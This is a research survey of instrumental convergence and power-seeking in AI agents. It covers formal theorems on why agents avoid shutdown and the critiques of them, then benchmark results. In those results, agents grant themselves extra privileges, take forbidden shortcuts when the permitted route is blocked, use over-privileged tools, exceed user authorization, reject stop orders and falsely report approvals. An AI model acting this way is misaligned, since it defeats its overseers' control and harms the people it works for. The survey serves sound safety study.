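Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves from harm, keep others from changing their goals and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. His opening example is a chess-playing robot that, without special precautions, will resist being turned off and try to break into other machines, although nobody programmed it to do either. Being turned off would stop it from winning games, and using more computers would probably help it win more.

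*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the usual statement of the instrumental convergence thesis, which is that some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. The same paper defends the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If both theses are right, people may be unable to predict what a highly intelligent agent will ultimately want, but can still predict some of the means it will use.

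Most of the objections concern the inference in Bostrom's statement from what would help an agent to what the agent will try to get. Administrator rights may help the website agent without the agent trying to get them. Whether it tries also depends on what it would have to give up, its chance of success and its other goals.

### Measuring power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the first formal theory of the idea. It uses Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step choice in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. A Markov decision process has states, actions and probabilities for the next state, which depend only on the current state and the chosen action. In a board game, for instance, the states are positions and the actions are moves.

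A reward function represents a goal by giving each state a number. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. A reward t steps in the future counts for γ^t of its value, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total discounted reward.

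Turner and colleagues asked how well an agent could do from a given state on average, over many possible goals. They call this average the state's POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R is a reward function drawn from some distribution of goals, and E is the average over that distribution. V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward an agent with that goal can expect to collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent's choices can't affect it. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step, since the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

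Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, and the POWER of that state is 1/2, the average of one such number. If an agent can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, the POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. POWER is therefore close to the ordinary idea of power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes.

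### Why more options are better for most goals

POWER depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal in the distribution is to be shut down, the shutdown state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a definition of "most goals" that didn't rely on one particular distribution.

They solve this by comparing each reward function with its rearrangements, which assign the same rewards to the states in a different order. For example, an agent can go left to a room with one place to stay or right to a room with two. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three places in six ways. The 3 is on the left in two arrangements and on the right in four, so going right is best in twice as many arrangements as going left.

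The general proof pairs each arrangement where going left is best with one where going right is best, by swapping the reward on the left with a particular one on the right. No two of these are paired with the same arrangement, so going right is best at least as often as going left. This holds for the rearrangements of any reward function, as long as the options on the right include a copy of those on the left.

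Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, while other actions lead to many states where it could stay. For most reward functions, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward should therefore avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. If the player moves into a ghost, the game ends on one final screen, while other moves keep thousands of lasting outcomes available. Staying alive is therefore best for most reward functions, even though most of them are unrelated to Pac-Man's normal score.

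The theorems cover optimal behaviour in a model with finitely many states, where the agent always knows which state it is in. Real agents are rarely optimal and rarely know everything relevant. Turner and colleagues give an example in which seeking POWER is not optimal for most goals. They only conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. They also note that an agent's goal is not chosen at random, because designers try to choose good goals.

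*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) dropped the requirement that behaviour be optimal. An agent's decision-making only has to be retargetable, roughly meaning that changing its goal or some other setting can redirect its choices. The same tendency follows if more of these changes lead towards the larger set of options than away from it.

### The website agent with and without a route to more access

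A simplified example shows what capability discipline changes. Suppose the company's website can end up in nine ways. With its present capabilities, the agent can choose between two of these outcomes, and with administrator rights it could choose any of the nine. As before, the agent's goal gives each outcome an independent random reward from 0 to 1, and there is no discounting. These numbers are only an illustration, since no real agent gets its goals this way.

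The chance that k such rewards are all below x is x^k. The average value of the highest is therefore

∫ k x^k dx (from 0 to 1) = k / (k + 1)

An agent that can choose between two outcomes gets 2/3 on average, while one that can choose among all nine gets 9/10. Each of the nine is equally likely to be the best, so if the agent can take administrator rights, doing so is optimal for 7/9 of goals, or 78%.

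If the company closes every route to those rights, the best outcome for 78% of goals is still one of the seven, but no action leads there. The agent picks the better of the two outcomes it can reach, and an observer could not tell that it would have preferred another. Clark (2026) draws the same distinction in *The Veto Variable*, an analysis of agents' reasons to weaken human control. Clark calls the value of weakening that control an incentive if some worthwhile action is available and "a regret where none is available".

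Suppose instead that the agent can ask the manager for administrator rights. Asking costs nothing, a refusal changes nothing, and the manager approves with probability q. The agent can then expect

q × (best of the nine) + (1 − q) × (best of the two)

This is never less than the better of the two, so asking is never worse for any goal. For 78% of goals, asking is strictly better whenever q is above zero.

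While the agent could take the rights itself, this request was worth nothing to it. Once the company removes the direct route, a request that is certain to succeed is worth 0.90 − 0.67 = 0.23 on average, and one with a 5% chance is worth about 0.012. The company has still greatly reduced the agent's prospects, from 0.90 to about 0.68, but the agent now has a reason to try to influence the manager. Capability discipline removes opportunities without changing what the agent wants, so closing one route makes any remaining route more valuable.

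Real requests take time, can make the manager suspicious and may use up a budget like the one Parkinson and colleagues propose. If these drawbacks reduce the agent's payoff by c, asking is worthwhile only when the best of the seven outcomes beats the better of the two by more than c/q. Under the same assumptions, this condition gives the following shares of goals for which the agent should ask.

| Cost of asking | Manager approves 5% of requests | Manager approves 50% of requests |
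|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 78% |
| 0.01 | 47% | 74% |
| 0.02 | 24% | 71% |

A small penalty for asking deters many requests if the manager rarely approves them, but makes little difference if the manager approves half of them. Penalizing requests is therefore a poor substitute for having a manager examine them.

### How strong is the bias?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. If Sia makes a single decision with no later choices, any two actions with different expected consequences are equally likely to be the better one, so nothing in this setting favours survival or gaining resources.

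Gallow does find three biases. Sia is somewhat more likely than chance to choose actions that leave less to luck, preserve her present desires or give her more choices later. But Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources, and concludes that the three biases at best weakly support Bostrom's view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

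The website example depends on the bias towards later choices. If administrator rights led to one of the seven outcomes at random, instead of letting the agent choose, taking them would be optimal for only 26% of goals instead of 78%. Access to more resources therefore creates the effect only if the agent can direct them, as an administrator can. A company designing grants could, for example, give the agent a service that adds servers automatically when the website is busy, without letting the agent decide what else runs on them.

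Gallow's other main point is that gaining resources and options has drawbacks. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and might fail. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk quickly would be irrational to acquire resources first. Even having more options can be a disadvantage, since choosing among them takes effort and other people may resent the agent for having them. Some people reply that the drawbacks would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so people who say this are already assuming something about the superintelligence's desires.

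Clark has a better reply, which avoids random goals. If a goal takes time to achieve, the chance that people will stop the agent or change its goal before then lowers its expected success. This assumes that the agent sees no benefit in people correcting it. Clark accepts that the argument gives only the direction of the incentive, and that nobody can predict what the agent will do without knowing the incentive's size.

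The meaning of "promoting" a goal is also unresolved. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of it. The website example assumes a simple one, that something promotes a goal if it raises the agent's expected reward.

### From useful power to catastrophe

Many warnings about AI rely on a stronger form of the thesis. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that the existing arguments don't establish the third claim. For example, money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no chance of being caught, because other people's welfare and the law also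 matter. An AI agent could likewise have several goals, some of which count against taking power.

Thorstad says Turner and colleagues' theorems mainly concern avoiding shutdown. An agent that wanted to disempower people would presumably resist being shut down, but resisting shutdown doesn't show that it wants to disempower anyone. High POWER is also compatible with any goal, including a selfless wish to benefit humanity.

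Thorstad also objects to how the theorems count outcomes. Suppose designers add Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the symmetry argument implies that entering it is best for most goals. Designers could then make agents safe just by telling them about Dreamland. If that sounds absurd because a sensible agent would see all the Dreamland states as much the same, then counting states is also a doubtful way to predict that agents will avoid shutdown.

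The website example has the same weakness. Suppose the two outcomes available without administrator rights each come in five background colours and are counted as ten, while the administrator's outcomes are still counted as seven. Taking administrator rights is then optimal for only 7 out of 17 goals, or 41%. If an administrator can change the colour too, the seven outcomes become 35 and the share returns to 78%. This correction works whenever greater access includes all the distinctions available without it. But the percentage still depends on what counts as a different outcome, and nobody knows which differences a particular AI agent would care about.

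Thorstad's most serious objection is that facts about rearranged goals are weak evidence about any actual agent. If someone would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, that is because upbringing and experience made the reverse preference unlikely, not because of luck. Training may likewise make some goals far more likely than their rearrangements, which is a good reason not to treat 78% as a forecast.

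However, the result that a free request is never worse holds for each goal separately, so it doesn't depend on how likely the goals are. It does assume that asking is free, that a refusal changes nothing and that the agent cares only about the final outcome. An agent that also cared about staying within its role could have a reason not to ask.

A company deciding what access to grant can also rely on a much weaker claim than Thorstad's third. An agent that uses a second server because its task would otherwise fail has exceeded its authority, whether or not it would ever want to disempower anyone.

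### Goals that agents learn in training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to answer the objection that trained agents don't have random goals. They assume that training gives an agent some goal under which its behaviour in training was optimal, and they call such goals training-compatible. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the training levels always had a coin at the end, so getting the coin and reaching the end of the level were both training-compatible goals. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

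In the proof, an agent in a new situation can shut down or continue. Any training-compatible goal that makes shutting down best can be turned into a new goal by swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for another state that the agent can reach and keep returning to. Neither state occurred in training, so the new goal fits the training equally well. But under the new goal the agent should continue, because it can collect the higher reward repeatedly, whereas in the model it would collect the shutdown reward only once.

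If there are n states the agent can keep returning to, each goal for which shutdown is best can be paired with n different goals for which continuing is best. Continuing is therefore best for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals for which the two options are not equally good, which is 90% if n is 9. The formula resembles the one for the website agent, but it gives a share of goals rather than an average reward.

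Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, is patient, and has finitely many states and actions. They also assume that rewards are never negative and that the agent can't reach any training state from the new situation. Finally, they assume that the agent's goal is chosen at random from all the goals compatible with training.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) rejects this last assumption. If it were true, an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would have learned nothing about stealing albino snakes, because it had never encountered one. Current models learn general features, such as what theft is, and use them in new situations. An agent that has often honoured requests to stop would therefore probably honour a new one.

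That is a strong reply to the figure n/(n + 1), but it doesn't show how to tell which general feature an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent generalised from its training, but it had learned the wrong feature. If the website agent has behaved well for a year with four narrow capabilities, it may have learned to respect the manager's wishes, or it may have learned to keep the website working by any available means. These would lead to different behaviour only when a new route to more access appears. Capability discipline prevents an agent from overstepping, so the company can't see whether it would overstep unless someone tests that separately.

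Good goals may not be enough either. Clark argues that an agent devoted to human welfare would have no reason to kill people, but could still have a reason to ensure that nobody ever overrode it. It might become indispensable or influence the people in charge. Because those people are few, harm to them might count for little in a goal that adds up everyone's welfare. This argument assumes that the agent is sure of its goal and its competence, and Clark accepts that agents uncertain about their goals could prefer to defer to people under some conditions. Thorstad similarly argues that a shutdown request is evidence that carrying on could have bad results. A refusal from the website manager could likewise be evidence that more access would do harm, giving the agent less reason to look for another route.

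### Agents close to absolute power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a limited version of the thesis. Tarsney describes an agent's situation by the lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible final outcomes. An agent has more power in one situation than in another if it can bring about all the same lotteries and some others. Tarsney proves that an agent with a randomly generated goal is more likely to choose the situation that gives it more power than the one that gives it less. If the larger set of lotteries extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose the situation with the larger set.

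Real choices rarely add options without removing any. Suppose an agent facing nine possible outcomes can either rule out one and leave the other eight equally likely, or make one three times as likely as each of the others. If eight outcomes are worth 1 to the agent and one is worth 0, it should rule out the worthless one, for an expected value of 1 instead of 0.91. If one outcome is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, it should make the valuable one more likely, for an expected value of 0.27 instead of 0.125. Neither power is greater for every kind of goal. Tarsney uses a case like this to prove that no ranking of all situations by power can predict which one an agent would prefer without some knowledge of its goals.

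Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception. No situation is better for achieving an agent's goal, whatever that goal is, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining such power, and little about agents in a world like today's, where nobody can hope for that much power and seeking it is usually risky.

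This gives capability limits an additional use. If they keep agents far from near-absolute power, an agent's behaviour will depend more on its particular goals, which its developers can influence. Miller's hope for a society of many limited agents is consistent with this. But Tarsney's result means only that the theory can't predict what these agents will do, and they may still try to get administrator rights.

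Limits can also make power more tempting. Tarsney notes that near-absolute power would tempt most agents unless pursuing it had serious downsides or their prospects without it were already very good. A narrow grant makes those prospects worse. In the website example, administrator rights are worth 0.23 on average to an agent that can reach two outcomes. If the company restricts it to one outcome, they are worth 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. The average benefit of seeking those rights then falls only if the restriction also cuts the agent's chance of getting them by more than 42%. Removing a capability the agent could have used to get around its limits may do that, but removing one unrelated to its access to the manager probably won't.

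The exception may also apply well short of world domination, because absolute power depends on which outcomes matter to the agent. If the website agent cares only about the website, administrator rights would let it bring about nearly every outcome it cares about. This is another reason to keep the right to issue capabilities separate from other administrator rights.

Dividing the rights would not help much if the people holding them did whatever the agent asked. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept anyone's choice of toppings. Each friend then has absolute power over the pizza, although nobody has taken any power from the others.

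## Experiments on whether AI agents take more authority than they need

The theorems describe what would help an agent, but not how often current agents try to get it. Researchers have begun to measure this by giving language models simulated jobs and recording what they do. Their studies cover three behaviours that are easy to confuse: seeking power unprompted, choosing more powerful tools than a task needs, and exceeding instructions.

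The website agent would be seeking power if, unprompted, it created a hidden login to keep using the server after the manager revoked its access. It would be choosing too strong a tool if it had a text editor but corrected a spelling mistake with a program that can rewrite the whole site. It would be exceeding its instructions if the manager asked for a summary of customers' complaints and it also replied to the customers. An agent might do either of the last two things out of haste or confusion, without seeking power.

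### Power-seeking without prompting

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux machine. In each run, a model worked through ten maintenance tasks in one conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. None of the tasks required extra access, but extra access might have looked useful. For example, a model that had to create an "auditor" user who could only read log files could also have given itself passwordless administrator rights.

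In each run, the instructions contained a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, a notice that its work would be reviewed for shortcuts, both messages, or neither. Each model did ten runs under each of these four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

A judging model flagged 51 of these tasks as power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed on 40 of them, or 1.4% of the total. Corrected for the judge's false alarms, rates for individual models ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The threat of termination did not noticeably increase power-seeking. The judge flagged 1% of tasks in runs with only the threat and 2% in runs with neither message, though both figures are based on very few cases.

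To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and carry on despite signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, but open power-seeking is easier to recognise than a subtle attempt. The human reviewers found no missed cases, though they checked only some of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had passed.

Even the highest rate probably includes some cases of confusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the names of later tasks and sometimes started on them before anyone had assigned them, guessing what they required.

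The low rates also depend on what Azarm and colleagues chose to count. They told the judge not to flag unnecessary administrator commands if using them was standard practice. They also left out refusals to stop working when ordered to, which were much more common. Partway through the runs, they sent the models a security alert that ordered them to abandon their work and included a code mentioned in their instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused to comply in about 40% of runs.

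Both models questioned whether the alert was genuine. Claude reasoned that an attacker had copied the code, because the alert arrived as an ordinary user message, which was the only way the researchers could send it. Such suspicion helps protect against prompt injection, so these refusals are weak evidence of a wish to stay in control. But someone who needs to stop the agent has the same problem whatever its reasons, which is an argument for revocable capabilities, since a manager can cut off the agent's access without its agreement.

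Power-seeking was also more common when models had trouble with a task. The judge flagged it in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer.

### When the permitted route fails

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) directly tested the effect of such obstacles. It gave ten models seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service is about to exceed its budget. The agent can scale the service down and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

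Each task had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for 1,680 runs in all. Ordinary code detected shortcuts by checking what the agent had changed, so the results depended little on a judge's opinion. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 | Share |
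|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route works | 4 | 1.9% |
| Same, but the task is critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Policy on the shortcut is vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

Telling the agents that the task was critical made no difference, but blocking the official route made shortcuts about nine times as common. The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts suggests that agents took shortcuts because they helped with the task. The overall 5.1% is a slightly inaccurate measure of how often agents broke a rule, because the policy permitted the shortcut in 18 of the 86 cases.

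These agents do not seem to have been gathering power for later. A review of the transcripts confirmed that the agent was using a shortcut for its task in 83 of the 86 cases, and in 74 of those it had tried the official route first. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against the user's interests, but some agents misreported what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, said that finance had approved an unauthorized transfer of credits.

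A grant that is too narrow for the task also blocks the official route, so how agents respond to being blocked matters for capability-based security. Most agents responded acceptably. When the budget task had no permitted solution, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished, but GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team.

An official way to report being stuck is easy to add and may help agents that respond as GLM-5.1 did. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs without this option and in 4 of 18 with it. A reminder of the policy worked equally well. With so few runs, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

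*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) has 5,874 tasks concerning cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems that copy themselves. In each, the agent has two simulated tools, a safe one and a harmful one that its instructions explicitly forbid. The safe tool fails every time, with an error message that attributes the failure to the underlying system. If the agent doesn't use the harmful tool, it receives up to twelve increasingly urgent messages, for example about deadlines or money.

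Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% on the study's measure of how often models choose the harmful tool under pressure. Tool names also affected the scores. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% when a harmful tool had a name like "force privilege escalation for log access", but 59.3% when it had one like "enable direct log access mode". The tool did the same thing in both cases, and the instructions contained the same warning. A model that holds no capability for a tool can't use it under any name, but companies that rely on the model's caution instead have reason to pay attention to what vendors call their tools.

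### Effects of training and wording

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting results, so it might strengthen habits that help with many goals. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for this effect in OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. The developers trained the model first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. They finished with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model whenever an automatic check confirmed its answer, for instance to a mathematics problem.

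The researchers gave 16 of these copies the same 76 written scenarios from a benchmark called InstrumentalEval, which covers behaviour such as evading shutdown, copying oneself and deceiving people. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of this behaviour, and answers scoring at least 0.5 counted as showing it. The share of such answers was 25.0% after the first phase and 38.2% after the second. It peaked at 46.1% early in reinforcement learning and fell to 11.8% by the end. In a larger model from the same family, the share fell from 35.5% after the first phase to 22.4% at the end.

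Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always make such answers more common, and a test of only the finished model would have missed the temporary rise. The size of the fall is less certain. The average score fell from 0.30 to 0.22, a smaller change than the fall in the share of cases. A second judging model's verdicts matched GPT-4o's on 69% of answers on average, but on only 55% at the peak.

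The test also scored the model's writing rather than its actions, so the model may only have become less likely to express such ideas. Alparslan and colleagues point out that a reward for correct mathematics gives a model little reason to acquire resources. Reinforcement learning on long tasks where extra access helps might have a different effect.

Results on this benchmark can also change greatly with the wording of the prompt. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added one of two short passages to the same scenarios. The first was an instruction to finish the objective without interruption and keep control of the resources needed for it. The second required openness and compliance with human overrides. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 Instruct model showed the behaviour in 81.69% of its answers with the first passage and 2.82% with the second.

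A short instruction can nearly eliminate such answers, which is reassuring, but an attacker who can change the prompt could presumably make them more common. Hoscilowicz compared only these two opposite passages, so the experiment doesn't show what the model does by default. It also relied on an automatic judge and written answers.

### Choosing stronger tools than the task needs

An agent can also use more authority than it needs without breaking any rule. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured this with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 scenarios. In each scenario, the agent has permission to use six tools, any of which could complete the task. Three are ordinary, and the other three have broader access or bypass safeguards. In one scenario, the agent has to record that an employee has a new manager. It can use the personnel system, but it can also write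 directly to the employee database or use master credentials to change every company directory.

The ordinary tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a stronger tool within five turns, before trying all the ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%.

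Most unnecessary uses of stronger tools came after errors. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool immediately in five scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The errors were unrelated to permissions, so the agent had no evidence that it needed more access.

A company can't always withhold the stronger tools, because the agent may need them for other work. Whether the agent uses them unnecessarily then depends on the model's habits, which ordinary safety training does not reliably improve. A training method that reduced one small Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7% increased its over-privileged choices from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at tool choice worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices to 27.0% while hardly affecting its scores on general tests.

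A simpler idea is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. When Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege, they suggested comparing four conditions: no information, an instruction to prefer least privilege, visible costs, and visible costs with an enforced budget. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) later tested the first three by running the ToolPrivBench scenarios on eight models. To show the costs, the researchers added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10", and one sentence explaining the labels.

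The labels had the largest effect on Qwen3.5-397B, whose rate of over-privileged choices fell by 19.3 percentage points. But this rate excludes choices made after the agent has tried all three ordinary tools, even though each would have worked on a second attempt. The other columns show whether the agent ever used a stronger tool.

| Information given to Qwen3.5-397B | Stronger tool too early | Stronger tool at any point | Task completed with ordinary tools only |
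|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction to prefer least privilege | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

With labels alone, the model mostly tried the ordinary tools first but still went on to use a stronger one. The instruction helped more, probably because it also told the model to retry tools at the same level. Even with both the labels and the instruction, the model used a stronger tool in nearly 40% of scenarios.

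Labels in the same format that gave each tool's response time did not reduce over-privileged choices in any model, so the labels' content mattered. When the researchers replaced 30% of the values in the original labels with random numbers, two smaller models responded almost as strongly. The method therefore tolerates honest mistakes, but an agent may also follow a false label, so the labels must come from a source that an attacker can't change.

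Avoiding strong tools can also keep an agent from completing its tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used them, but without labels or the instruction it completed only 19.9% of tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, received three errors, then stopped and reported the failure.

### Exceeding instructions

A computer system usually lets an agent do more than its user's instructions permit. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents stay within what the user authorized. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had done something its user hadn't authorized, and turned them into 286 tasks. Each task specifies what the user asked for, what counts as finishing, and which actions would exceed the request. In one example, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right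 answer, but it also posts sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

The researchers deliberately left the unauthorized actions technically possible but made sure no task required them. They tested four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three software frameworks for running agents. Agents exceeded their instructions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3. A model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97 of its decisions about authorization.

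Agents exceeded their instructions almost as often at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low effort (19.3%). Models that completed more tasks didn't exceed their instructions any less often. In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when an attacker had planted an instruction (17.6%). A company that defends its agents only against attackers would therefore miss many of these cases.

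Zhang and colleagues interpret the overall rate as one overstep for every five tasks a user delegates. Their data don't support that, because they built the tasks from situations in which agents had already overstepped, and ordinary work may well contain fewer of these. However, the judge looked only for the actions on each task's list, so the true rate on these tasks could be higher.

Agents exceeded their instructions in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of runs where they did not. The difference remained after adjusting for the model, framework, effort and subject of the task. But the agents chose when to ask, so they may have asked more often in tasks where they were less likely to overstep anyway. The simulated user also refused every unauthorized action an agent proposed. Real people are less reliable. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment,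 they approved 55% of requests that broke a restriction.

Capability-based security could have prevented some of these oversteps. In one run, the user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to find a sales target in its workspace, but the agent searched the home directory outside the workspace and read a private finance file. With access only to the workspace, it could not have opened that file. Permission to read a forum need not include permission to post there. But someone has to work out these limits for each request.

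### Why the rates differ

| Study | What counted | What the agent faced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azarm and colleagues | Gaining control beyond what the task needs | Ordinary maintenance work | 0% to 5.6%, by model |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Taking a shortcut | Official route open or blocked | 1.9% or 17.6% |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Using a forbidden, harmful tool | Safe tool always fails, rising pressure | 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
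| Yang and colleagues | Using a stronger tool too early | Ordinary tools fail at first | Above 30% for six of eleven models |
| Zhang and colleagues | Taking a listed unauthorized action | Situations based on real oversteps | 10.5% to 26.6%, by configuration |

Results vary partly because the studies use different definitions. ToolPrivBench would usually count an agent as over-privileged if it used administrator rights for a routine job, but the judge in the Linux study had instructions to ignore this. Pressure seems to matter at least as much. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 5.56% in the Linux study and 79.0% when the safe tool never worked, though these rates can both be right because they measure different things.

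Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* that 84.80% of carefully written injection attacks succeeded.

Technical details also affect the results. Llama-3.1-8B made over-privileged choices in 55.9% of the ToolPrivBench scenarios in the original study but only 12.9% in the follow-up, which used the same scenarios and the same basic prompt. After its first error in the follow-up, the model often called tools that didn't exist, so it never got as far as choosing a stronger tool. A low rate of over-privileged choices can mean that a model is bad at the task. Grok 4 Fast, which had the best result in the Linux study, completed at most 43% of its tasks and tended to give up early.

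An agent may also behave differently if it suspects a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that the model clearly mentioned it might be in a test in 11 of 1,680 transcripts, and in ten of those it did not take the shortcut. Nobody knows how many models suspected a test without writing it down. Suspecting a test doesn't necessarily improve behaviour. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed, Claude models attacked real systems partly because they dismissed evidence that the exercise was not a simulation.

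Most of the models in these studies are out of date. The Linux study used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5, and the ToolPrivBench studies used models of similar age. Zhang and colleagues tested the most recent ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors to these too. We can't tell from these studies whether newer models overstep less, because each study used different tasks and definitions. Obstacles increased overstepping in several experiments with different models, so that pattern is more likely to persist in newer models than any particular rate.

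### A direct test of narrower grants

None of these experiments compares the same agent on the same work under broad and narrow permissions. ToolPrivBench always offers both ordinary and stronger tools, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately enforced no limits. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) studies agents that are technically able to use one another's resources, and it also holds permissions fixed. Parkinson and colleagues proposed an enforced budget, which would come closest to a direct test, but the follow-up left it out.

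A direct test could have the website agent run a simulated company's website for several months under three grants. One would give it administrator rights, and another only the four capabilities its work requires. The third would withhold something it needs, because the experiments with blocked routes suggest that agents behave differently when they can't finish a task. The simulation would have to include ways for the agent to gain authority, such as a manager who can approve requests, a pipeline that runs the agent's code, and a way to earn money. Real people would have to play the manager in at least some runs, since a simulated manager who always refused would remove one of the most important ways to gain authority.

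At regular intervals, the researchers would record the agent's permissions and list the outcomes it could cause alone or with others, as Chen and colleagues did for coding agents. They could also estimate its other forms of power, for instance by measuring how long the company would need to replace it. Existing studies are too short to track power this way. ToolPrivBench allows five turns, Zhang and colleagues set a five-minute deadline, and a full run of the Linux study lasts at most 250 turns.

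The researchers should also count attempts and successes separately, because a narrow grant could increase attempts while reducing successes. In the workplace tasks, agents attempted a forbidden route in 1.9% of runs when their grant was sufficient and in 17.6% when it was not. At those rates, an insufficient grant would reduce successes only if it also made each attempt at least 89% less likely to succeed. The 89% figure is unreliable because the baseline has only four cases, but the example shows why counting permissions alone could be misleading.

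If the behaviour is rare, the test would also need many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 independent runs under each grant. About 50 would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one between open and blocked routes.
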